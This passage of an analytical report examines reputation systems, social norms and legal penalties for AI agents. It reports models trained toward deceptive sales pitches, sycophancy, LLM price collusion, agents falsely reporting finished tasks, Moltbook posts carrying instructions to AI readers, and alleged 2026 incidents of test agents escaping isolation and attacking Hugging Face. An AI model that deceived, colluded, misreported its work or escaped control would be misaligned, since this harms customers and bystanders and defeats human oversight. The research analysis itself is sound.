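Friedman and Resnick also describe a later model by Tadelis (2000), in which owners can sell their names privately when they leave the market. An owner about to leave then still has a reason to behave well, which eases the last-round problem in the donation game. If Ames plans to close on Friday but can sell its name on Saturday, lying on Thursday lowers the price it will get.

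The same sale can also give the name to a buyer who will misuse it. Suppose an honest wholesaler would earn 8,000 more with Ames's name than with a new one, while Bell could use the name to sell one uncertified batch for an extra 10,000. Bell can outbid the wholesaler. But if customers limit how much they order from any seller, so that Bell could gain only 5,000 before they find out, the wholesaler can outbid Bell.

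Making every sale public would warn customers. But if they ignored all ratings from before the sale, nobody would pay for the name, and Ames would again have nothing to lose by lying on Thursday. As a compromise, customers could give the earlier ratings less weight. The discount probably has to be larger for AI agents than for most companies, because someone who buys a company often keeps its staff, whereas the new owner of an agent can replace its model and instructions in minutes.

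### Agent registries and their reviewers

Developers are already building public records for AI agents. The best-studied is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible *blockchains*, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It is meant to let agents from different organisations find and trust each other without having dealt before (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025). People from the Ethereum Foundation, Google, Coinbase and the wallet company MetaMask wrote it, according to Singh (2026). The standard has three registries.

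| Registry | What it records | Who may write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An ID number, its owner, and a link to a file describing the agent | Anyone may register an agent. Its owner, or an operator the owner appoints, may change the file. |
| Reputation | A score, optional tags for what the score measures, and an optional link to details | Anyone with a wallet, except the agent's owner and operators |
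| Validation | The result of an independent check of the agent's work | The validator that the agent's owner or operator asked |

The rule for the Reputation Registry comes from Quicknode (2026), which describes the deployed version. In earlier drafts, an agent had to authorise each customer who wanted to rate it. That would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but a dishonest agent could have refused to authorise the customers it planned to cheat. An owner could also have authorised its own fake customers, and a draft that Ethereum published acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible. Owners can likewise get around the ban on rating their own agents by opening another wallet.

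The first two registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues collected everything recorded there and on two other blockchains up to 13 May, and found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
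| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The percentages of Sybils depend on the researchers' rule for flagging coordinated reviewers, which may catch some legitimate ones. The costs are harder to dismiss. If a seller can earn 10,000 dollars from a forged certificate and replace a ruined reputation for five cents, the threat of losing that reputation won't deter the forgery.

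*AgentValve* also reports that more than 98 percent of ratings in the same registries include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On each blockchain, one top rating would raise the median rated agent's score above 90. Requiring proof of payment would help, but Bell could still pay itself from one wallet to another and lose only the transaction fee.

Few of these agents seem to do any business. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, looked at Ethereum up to 9 June and found that about 95 percent of its agents had no recorded reviewer, and that agents rarely rated each other. Much of what agents do is never recorded on a blockchain, so they may do more business than these figures show. Even so, the findings are weak evidence about how reputation would work in a market where honest agents had something to protect.

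ERC-8004 attaches the record to a token that isn't tied to any of the four candidates above. The owner can link the token to a different file, change the model behind the token, or transfer the token to someone else. According to Xiong and colleagues, a transfer clears the agent's payment address, but the ratings are stored under the agent's ID number, and nothing in the specification removes them.

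Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, counted 1,961 ownership transfers among the first 10,000 agents. Most probably weren't sales of good reputations, because 83 percent happened within about a day and a half of the first registration, when agents had hardly any reputation to sell. The ten largest owners held about half of these agents, and a single address wrote 66 percent of the ratings. Liu cautions that this concentration doesn't prove bad intent.

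Each blockchain also has its own registries. The developer who wrote *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* runs one agent on three blockchains, where it has three ID numbers and three unconnected reputations. An agent in this position has to earn a good reputation separately on each blockchain, and a bad reputation on one does not carry over to the others.

### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose tying the record to something harder to replace. In their terms, *thin* identity connects an AI's action to a human principal, so a court can find the person responsible. *Thick* identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They think the law also needs thick identity because even a careful owner often can't foresee or monitor an agent's decisions, and in those cases a penalty should reach the agent that made the decision.

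Their solution is the *A-corp*, a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

An A-corp acts only through a cryptographic key. The agent that holds the main key can issue limited permissions to others, so that one copy may only read catalogues and another may spend up to 100 dollars. A supplier checks the permission without having to know which model or copy is using it. Whatever an agent does with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp can't blame a copy that no longer exists, and it keeps the same record when its agents are copied or updated.

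This gives the A-corp a thin identity almost by definition, but the argument for thick identity is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues reason that agents need money and computing power for nearly any goal, and the A-corp holds both, so an agent with the main key would give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their assets and disappear. The survivors would behave like single agents with coherent goals and avoid fines, which take away resources they need.

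This sorting takes time, and the A-corps that fail may do a lot of harm first. An A-corp's goals can also be coherent but dishonest. If Bell set up an A-corp to sell one forged batch and then close, every copy inside it could share that goal.

Bell could then open another A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital requirements to discourage owners from creating a new A-corp for every instance, but these requirements would stop whitewashing only if they cost Bell more than it gains from the forgery. The public list of owners may be the better safeguard, because a factory could look up the new A-corp, find Bell's name, and judge the new A-corp by Bell's old record.

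## When approval rewards harmful conduct

A seller that can't shed its record has to care about its ratings, so it will learn whatever conduct earns good ones, which may not be what the people who set up the ratings wanted. Buyers may reward a lie because they can't tell it is one. Sellers may reward each other for conduct that harms their customers. A group may also keep punishing anyone who breaks a norm that benefits nobody.

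These failures show up in different ways. If approval rewards deception, ratings rise while accuracy falls, and only someone with better information than the audience can detect the decline. If a group enforces a norm at outsiders' expense, its members prosper and have few complaints, so detecting the harm requires measuring what outsiders lose. If punishment sustains a pointless norm, everyone complies even though nobody benefits, and a similar group with a different history may enforce the opposite norm.

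### Training a model to please customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model read a real Amazon product description and wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different life stories, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Other versions of the model wrote campaign statements for political candidates or social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

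El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o compared every message with its source and flagged false or misleading ones. People checked 20 of these judgments for each task and agreed with 18. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
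|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, and nearly tripled in one. But Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, so competing for approval doesn't always make a model less honest.

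The paper's abstract makes the sales result look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3 percent gain, deception rose by 5.7 percent. The 14 percent is Llama's increase in the table, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate of misleading pitches.

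El and Zou got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they replaced the life stories with demographic details such as age, education and income. With text feedback, Llama's rate of misleading pitches rose from 2.4 to 3.6 percent, and the rate was higher in all three checks. Populist campaign rhetoric also increased for both models with both audiences. Disinformation didn't increase on average in campaign statements with the new audience, and it increased in social media posts in only one of four cases.

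The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product description. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", which the description never mentioned. Customers could not tell that the model had added this detail, and they never received the case, so they could not complain about it. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this only shows that the pitches were persuasive.

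In the market that Zhu and colleagues simulated, buyers wrote reviews after learning the quality of what they bought, and those reviews made sellers more honest. Because the timing of approval matters, a wholesaler that trains its agent on orders should wait for returns and complaints before it counts an order as a success. Waiting would catch a wrong colour or a missing part, but not a false pressure rating that no one tests for years.

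Developers can also refuse to do some of this training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on campaign material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

### Flattery and counterfeit votes

An audience can also reward a model for *sycophancy*, researchers' term for telling people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

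OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". When it first announced the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

This should help when users come to regret the advice, but some never will. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, while the other person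 in the conflict had no way to rate those answers.

Approval may also be fake. On Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, AI agents post, comment and vote on each other's posts. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) analysed 19,802 posts from the network's first days. About 2.6 percent contained instructions aimed at AI readers, such as a request to upvote the post. A manifesto calling for a "total purge" of humanity had more than 65,000 upvotes.

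Riegler and Gautam warn that the votes may partly reflect manipulation, so they don't establish that the agents encouraged each other's hostility to people. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says the most manipulative agents "were instructed to have this behaviour". A few accounts also produced much of the worst material. Simula's published abstract attributes 86 percent of manipulation content to one account, though this represents only 18 of 21 comments. *When Agents Talk* (2026) traces 7,179 harmful posts to two apparent spam campaigns on a single day.

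Agents on Moltbook rarely express disapproval. *Form Without Function* (2026), which covers 394,221 posts, found almost no downvotes, little connection between an agent's reputation score and the quality of its posts, and no evidence that agents enforced norms. Votes do vary by topic, though. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that posts mentioning cryptocurrency had an average score of 34, compared with 96 for other posts, but drew 35 percent more comments. The comparison is rough because the paper's keywords for cryptocurrency included part of the site's own name. A developer who rewarded an agent for comments could therefore teach it to promote coins, while rewarding it for votes could teach it to avoid them.

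None of these findings shows that votes changed what the agents posted, so Moltbook is weak evidence that agents learn bad conduct from approval. It is better evidence that a vote count is a poor training signal when votes are free and operators can tell their agents how to vote.

### Sellers that avoid a price war

The buyers in El and Zou's experiment were the victims of the lies they rewarded, whereas in a cartel, the people who approve of the conduct profit from it at others' expense.

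In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each agent ran on GPT-4 and saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents couldn't communicate with each other and weren't told that their competitor was a computer program. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

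To work out the stakes from the paper's demand formula, suppose there are 100 potential customers and each unit costs 1 to make. At the *competitive price*, neither seller can earn more in a round by changing only its own price. The *monopoly price* is what a single owner of both sellers would charge.

| Prices | Profit of seller A | Profit of seller B | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 94 |
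| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 73 |
| A charges 1.66 and B charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 | 84 |

If both charge 1.92, A can gain about 7 in one round by undercutting B. If B responds with a price war and both charge the competitive price in the next round, A loses about 11. Patient sellers that expect this response will keep their prices high.

Fish and colleagues ran the game 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to consider risky or aggressive options and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and the first produced profits close to a monopolist's. A wholesaler could choose either wording without meaning to overcharge anyone. The paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

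The agents reacted mildly to each other's prices. A price cut of 1 by the competitor was followed in the next round by a cut of about 0.10 by the agent under the first prompt, and 0.02 under the second. This pattern is consistent with punishing price cuts, but the agents might also have been treating the competitor's price as a guide to what customers would pay.

The researchers also tested whether fear of a price war affected prices. They rewound the runs to an early round, deleted the agent's notes, and inserted a sentence, such as a warning to avoid drastic price drops. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average, or about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. Fear of retaliation can raise prices, but it probably explains only part of the result, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned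 a price war.

Two silent sellers hardly make a group with a norm, since there is no bystander and nobody has labelled undercutting as wrong. A larger group of sellers that can gossip could have one. By keeping its price at 1.92, A gives up a gain of about 7 and spares B a loss of about 14. Keeping the price up is therefore a favour, like sending a rival a valve in the donation game, except that the customers pay for it. Whatever sustains favours between sellers can also sustain a cartel. Under a rule like standing, a seller that undercuts gets a bad reputation, and the others can punish it without harming their own reputations.

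An excellent rating from other sellers may therefore mean that a seller reliably keeps prices high, so buyers need to know who wrote the ratings. Customer ratings may also miss the problem, because customers may not notice that they are overpaying if every seller charges the same. They are even less useful when a company harms strangers, since buyers rarely punish companies for that.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can pass tests individually and still drift into collusion when they interact. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it had performed best at setting prices with no competitor, which would count in its favour in most tests. A companion paper to *Institutional AI* (2026) describes other forms of collusion to look for. In one earlier experiment, companies run by language models divided up a market without communicating, by specialising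 in different products. In another study, a platform and its sellers independently learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents.

An auditor should therefore run the agents together and compare their prices with the competitive level. This is easy in a simulation, where the auditor knows costs and demand, but in a real valve market both are uncertain, which makes the competitive price uncertain too.

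### Punishment can sustain almost anything

The sellers benefit from their high prices, but punishment may sustain even a norm that benefits nobody. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, argued this in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. A group has n members, and its norm requires each of them to do something that costs c. Each such act changes the group's total welfare by b, which everyone shares equally. If a member refuses, each of the others punishes it by taking away p. The member saves c but also gives up its own share of b, so it is better off complying if

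(n − 1) × p > c − b/n.

Suppose a group has 20 members, each member loses 5 by performing an act, and each punishment takes away 1. A member that refuses is punished by the other 19 and loses 19. Refusing saves the member 3 if the act benefits the group by 40 in total, 5 if the act is useless, and 7 if it harms the group by 40. The punishment exceeds the saving in all three cases. When the act is harmful, every member would be 45 better off if they all stopped, but a member that stops alone ends up 12 worse off.

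Boyd and Richerson explain why anyone punishes with a *moralistic* strategy, in which members punish those who break the norm and also those who fail to punish. Suppose a member loses 1 by punishing a violator. A member who doesn't punish avoids that loss but then loses 19 when the others punish them. Once everybody complies, there is hardly anyone to punish, so members lose almost nothing by keeping the strategy. It is much harder to start, because a lone moralist would have to punish everyone else. The norm a group ends up with can therefore depend on where it began, as it did for the simulated agents that settled on a crop none of them preferred.

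Even if the argument is right, harmful norms may be less common than useful ones, because people can leave a group with a ruinous norm or a better-organised group can displace it. These pressures could be weak for AI agents if their operators all have to use the same marketplace.

Groups can also settle on a convention without anyone trying to enforce it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 language model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents separately picked a name from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and its prompt didn't mention a wider group. The groups still settled on a single name.

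The agents settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference between them at the start. Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*. It develops as agents respond to one another, so a developer who tests one agent at a time won't find it.

They then added agents that always used a different name, whatever the others did. Once this committed minority was large enough, the whole group switched to its name. The size needed varied widely between models. The agents had no reason to prefer one name to another, so they had little reason to resist the switch. They would probably hold on longer to a norm that benefited them. Still, the experiment suggests that if the 200 fake accounts Bell opened to praise its own valves all treated an expired certificate as good enough, other agents might start to do the same.

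### Adding concern for the worst-off

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) object that an agent which learns norms from existing behaviour will pick up unjust ones too. They count Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner among the methods with this weakness. Their remedy, RAWL·E, uses the philosopher John Rawls's *maximin* principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible.

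A RAWL·E agent sanctions itself by checking, after each action, whether the lowest well-being in the group has risen. It adds 0.4 to its reward if so, subtracts 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but didn't, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged. It doesn't need the other agents' approval, so they can't teach it to ignore a weak member of the group.

The researchers tested this with four agents that gather berries to stay alive. In one version, each agent has its own plot, some plots grow more berries than others, and agents can throw berries to each other. An agent's well-being is the number of days it could survive on its health and its stock of berries. Ordinary learners also got a reward for throwing berries. RAWL·E agents got smaller rewards than ordinary learners for gathering and eating, to offset the extra reward.

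RAWL·E agents more often learned norms such as throwing a berry to a struggling neighbour when one's own health is good. The average well-being of the worst-off agent rose from 7.2 to 10.8 days, and the group's total rose from 51.5 to 59.8. Inequality, measured by the Gini index (0 means everyone has the same), fell from 0.20 to 0.10 for well-being and from 0.14 to 0.06 for berries eaten. The gains in food and survival were small. The worst-off agent ate 4.5 berries instead of 3.8, which could be chance, and groups survived for 48.2 of 50 steps instead of 47.4. Agents rewarded for helping the worst-off would be expected to do so, but it is encouraging that the group as a whole was not worse off as a result.

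The remedy is less promising for the valve trade. The extra reward for an action depends only on how the worst-off agent fares in the next step, and a factory with a cheap uncertified valve is better off until the valve bursts. The sale could therefore earn a reward, and the agent could learn to avoid it only if its training ran long enough to include the burst. The method also can't help a group choose between norms that are equally good for its worst-off member. In the crop game, the unluckiest agents get 1 point per berry whichever colour becomes the norm, so a RAWL·E agent would have no reason to move the group away from the colour nobody prefers.

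The biggest difficulty is deciding whose well-being counts. This choice matters a lot in the pricing game, where the 100 customers together gain 71.5 from the market at the competitive price but only 32.7 at the monopoly price, by the standard formula for this kind of demand. The table applies maximin to three lists of who counts.

| Who counts | Worst-off at competitive price | Worst-off at monopoly price | Price that maximin favours |
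|---|---|---|---|
| The two sellers | 22.3 | 33.7 | Monopoly |
| The two sellers, and the customers as one party | 22.3 | 32.7 | Monopoly |
| The two sellers and each customer separately | 0.72 | 0.33 | Competitive |

If only the sellers count, concern for the worst-off favours the cartel. Counting the customers as a single party doesn't change this, because their combined gain at the competitive price is larger than either seller's profit. The result changes only when each customer counts separately.

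The people who judge an agent and the people its conduct affects are often different groups, and a developer has to choose both. Ratings should come mainly from people who bear the consequences and can find out what happened, such as the factory's engineer after she has tested the valve. The families next door can't rate a valve they don't know about, so the agent needs another measure of the risk to them. RAWL·E's berry gatherers could observe everyone's well-being directly, but a valve agent would have to rely on a substitute, such as the share of its valves that pass inspection. It could learn to raise that share by choosing lenient inspectors.

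## Making legal penalties matter to an AI agent

The families who live next to the factory can sue if a valve bursts, even though they can't rate its valves. But damages prevent the next accident only if they change what somebody does. A court could penalise the companies that build and use the agent, since those companies already care about money. It could penalise the agent itself, if agents could own property and cared about losing it. Or developers could build agents that obey the law even when nobody would punish them for breaking it.

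### Making the company pay

Courts don't need a theory of machine responsibility to penalise a company for what its software does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar view of agents. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

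The best argument for this approach is that it penalizes someone who already responds to penalties. A wholesaler can react to a fine without understanding its agent, for example by no longer letting the agent write product descriptions.

But Ferguson's description doesn't fit an agent that does something nobody asked for. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up their home internet connection. Seventeen copies of one agent work on this and consult several other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents visit the user because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Some of the models involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change. Fining the user would teach them little except to refuse such offers.

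Owners may also misjudge what an agent has done because they rely on its reports. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts and free use of their own virtual machines, then had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Several agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. One had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its whole email program, without properly checking that the information was gone. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study doesn't measure how common these are, but an owner who read only the agents' reports would have missed some of them.

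Blycha and colleagues reply that legally, a company need only have been able to foresee the *kind* of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Since many companies have now reported agents that exceeded their instructions, anyone who deploys an agent knows that it may do something unexpected. On this view, the company accepted the risk of unpredictable behavior and can't use it as an excuse. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar, makes a similar argument. He would have courts examine five sets of human choices, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*: the objective, the training, the permissions and safeguards at deployment, the user's instructions, and the monitoring afterwards.

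This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. A company can be liable for a harm it has no sensible way to prevent, so it matters which company pays.

Suppose 3,000 wholesalers use the same model, and false descriptions by each wholesaler's agent cause 20,000 of harm a year. Each wholesaler could prevent this harm by checking every description, at a cost of 40,000 a year. The developer could prevent it for all of them by spending 3 million on retraining, or 1,000 per wholesaler. If the wholesalers are liable, none of them will check, because paying the damages is cheaper. If the developer is liable, it will retrain the model, because it would otherwise owe 60 million a year in damages.

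Holding the wholesalers liable could produce the same result if they could tell which models were honest, since each would pay up to 20,000 a year extra for an honest model. But if they can't tell, no developer gains by retraining.

Developers can also use contracts to shift the loss to customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes one large provider's new terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The families next door never agreed to those terms, so they could still try to sue the developer, but the developer might then recover the money from the wholesaler. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, would instead expose both the builders and the users of agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. It had not become law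 by November.

Insurance may not cover these losses. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) concludes that a victim's cyber insurance will often pay out after an attack by an AI agent, but that the policy of the company running the agent won't automatically cover an attack on someone else. The company's insurance for professional errors will generally apply only if the company did something wrong. A careful company that is strictly liable for its agent could therefore have to pay damages without insurance. That risk may lead rich companies to use agents less, but companies with few assets have little to lose, as in Shavell's account of judgment-proof injurers.

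### What happened after the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa* reports that Anthropic's Claude models had also breached three organisations during security tests. One model uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

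Officials directed their response mainly at OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with an investigative subpoena in September and sued it on 16 November. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition demanding more transparency from it (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, although it took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

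California's case depends on foreseeability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards during training and experiments, and that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the state was singling out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The state's claims were still allegations as of December 2026.

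The fines in California's lawsuit against OpenAI could be tiny compared with the money invested in AI. California wants 2,500 dollars from each defendant for each violation, and OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be 400,000 dollars. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that AI-related businesses in California attracted 366 billion dollars of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, for instance one for each person who read a misleading statement. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, which could hurt the company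 far more than the fines.

According to TecnoAndroid, the complaint says that OpenAI had made only 27 of the 80 incidents public. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself, and nobody knows how many incidents it missed. A company that expects to pay for every incident it reports has a reason to look for fewer. Regulators could counter this by fining companies much more for incidents they hide than for those they disclose.

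It is unclear whether any laboratory lost customers over the break-ins. Evidence on corporate misconduct suggests that they might not have, because companies rarely lose much business for harming bystanders, and Hugging Face was a bystander. But customers who give an OpenAI agent access to their computers have more reason to worry than people who buy paint from a polluter.

OpenAI says it has strengthened the controls on its agents, isolated its test environments better, and put more resources into stopping misbehaviour quickly. It also published technical reports. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the lawsuit, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its testing before releases. OpenAI responded within months, before any court had imposed a penalty, and made most of these changes before California sued.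 We can't tell from the timing whether it feared a lawsuit, was embarrassed, or was alarmed by what its agents could do.

### Giving the agent something to lose

Arbel and colleagues want penalties to reach the agent itself when its owner couldn't have foreseen what it did. Arbel's two coauthors, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, had earlier made the more ambitious argument, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), that letting AI systems own property would make humans safer.

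They consider future AI systems that can carry out long-term plans and whose goals conflict with ours. Each side can leave the other alone or try to disable it permanently. The table uses illustrative numbers for the payoff structure they describe and lists the AI's payoff first.

| Without rights | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves humans alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
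| AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The AI does better by attacking whatever humans do (5 instead of 3 if humans don't attack, 1 instead of 0 if they do). The same holds for humans, so both attack and get 1 each. Neither side can escape this social dilemma by promising peace, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have. Contract rights would let an AI work for a human and rely on being paid later. Property rights would let it keep the payment, and the right to sue for damages would protect it from people who steal or destroy what it owns. Humans and AIs could then both profit from many small deals, which a war between them would end.

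Suppose trade is worth 0.2 a year to each side, and each side values a gain next year at 95 percent of the same gain this year. All trade from this year on is then worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 4 to each side, and they get this only if neither attacks.

| With rights and trade | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves humans alone | 7, 7 | 0, 5 |
| AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

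An AI that expects to be left alone now gets 7 from peace and 5 from attacking. Salib and Goldstein argue that a bare right not to be harmed needlessly, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety. The table shows why, since humans would lose nothing by violating such a right, whereas ending trade would hurt both sides.

War remains possible, however, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1 instead of 0). In this example, peace is the better choice only for a side that puts the chance of an attack below two thirds. The result also depends on patience. If each side values next year's gains at only 80 percent of this year's, trade is worth 1 and attacking is better again. Developers now replace their models every few months, and an AI that expects to be replaced has hardly any future trade to protect unless it cares about what its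 successor will earn.

An AI with property would also have something a court could take. Salib and Goldstein write about war, but several proposals apply this idea to ordinary commercial agents.

**A fund for each agent.** Roman law let a master set aside money and goods, called a *peculium*, for a slave to trade with. The master still owned the peculium, but people who did business with the slave could sue the master for up to its value. Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher, suggested a digital version for robots in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). It would assure customers there was money to pay them and limit how much owners could lose.

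Such a fund compensates victims, but it deters an agent only if the agent's objective includes preserving the fund. Suppose the wholesaler puts 5,000 into a fund for its valve agent, and a lie about a certificate would bring in 10,000 with a 20 percent chance of detection. If the agent's objective is still the wholesaler's profit, it will lie, because the lie gains 10,000 and the expected loss from the fund is at most 1,000. Without the cap on the owner's losses, a court could make the lie unprofitable by fining the wholesaler more than 50,000.

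Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh propose a registration system for agents in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). Companies have to register before they can trade in their own name, and victims can use the register to find out whom to sue. An agent could have a similar legal identity, backed by assets. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own registry design, argue that organisations should refuse to deal with unregistered agents. If they did, losing its registration would set back any agent whose objective depends on making future deals, even if that objective doesn't involve money.

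In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. They compare it to a ship whose owner is hidden behind foreign shell companies. Under maritime law, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims, without anyone having to believe the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to penalties without having the right to vote. A court could then seize an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software.

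Arresting a ship deters wrongdoing because somebody wants the ship back. With an ownerless agent, there is no such person. Seizing its money would still compensate its victims, and stopping its software would prevent further harm if no copies were running elsewhere. But whether the threat of seizure would make the agent more careful depends on its goals.

Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* that fines and prison work on people because people value money and freedom, which AI agents don't value by default. Roman slaves are a poor comparison here because many of them hoped to buy their freedom with their savings. Arbel and colleagues reply that money is useful for nearly any goal, but that gives an agent no reason to avoid a fine imposed after its task is done.

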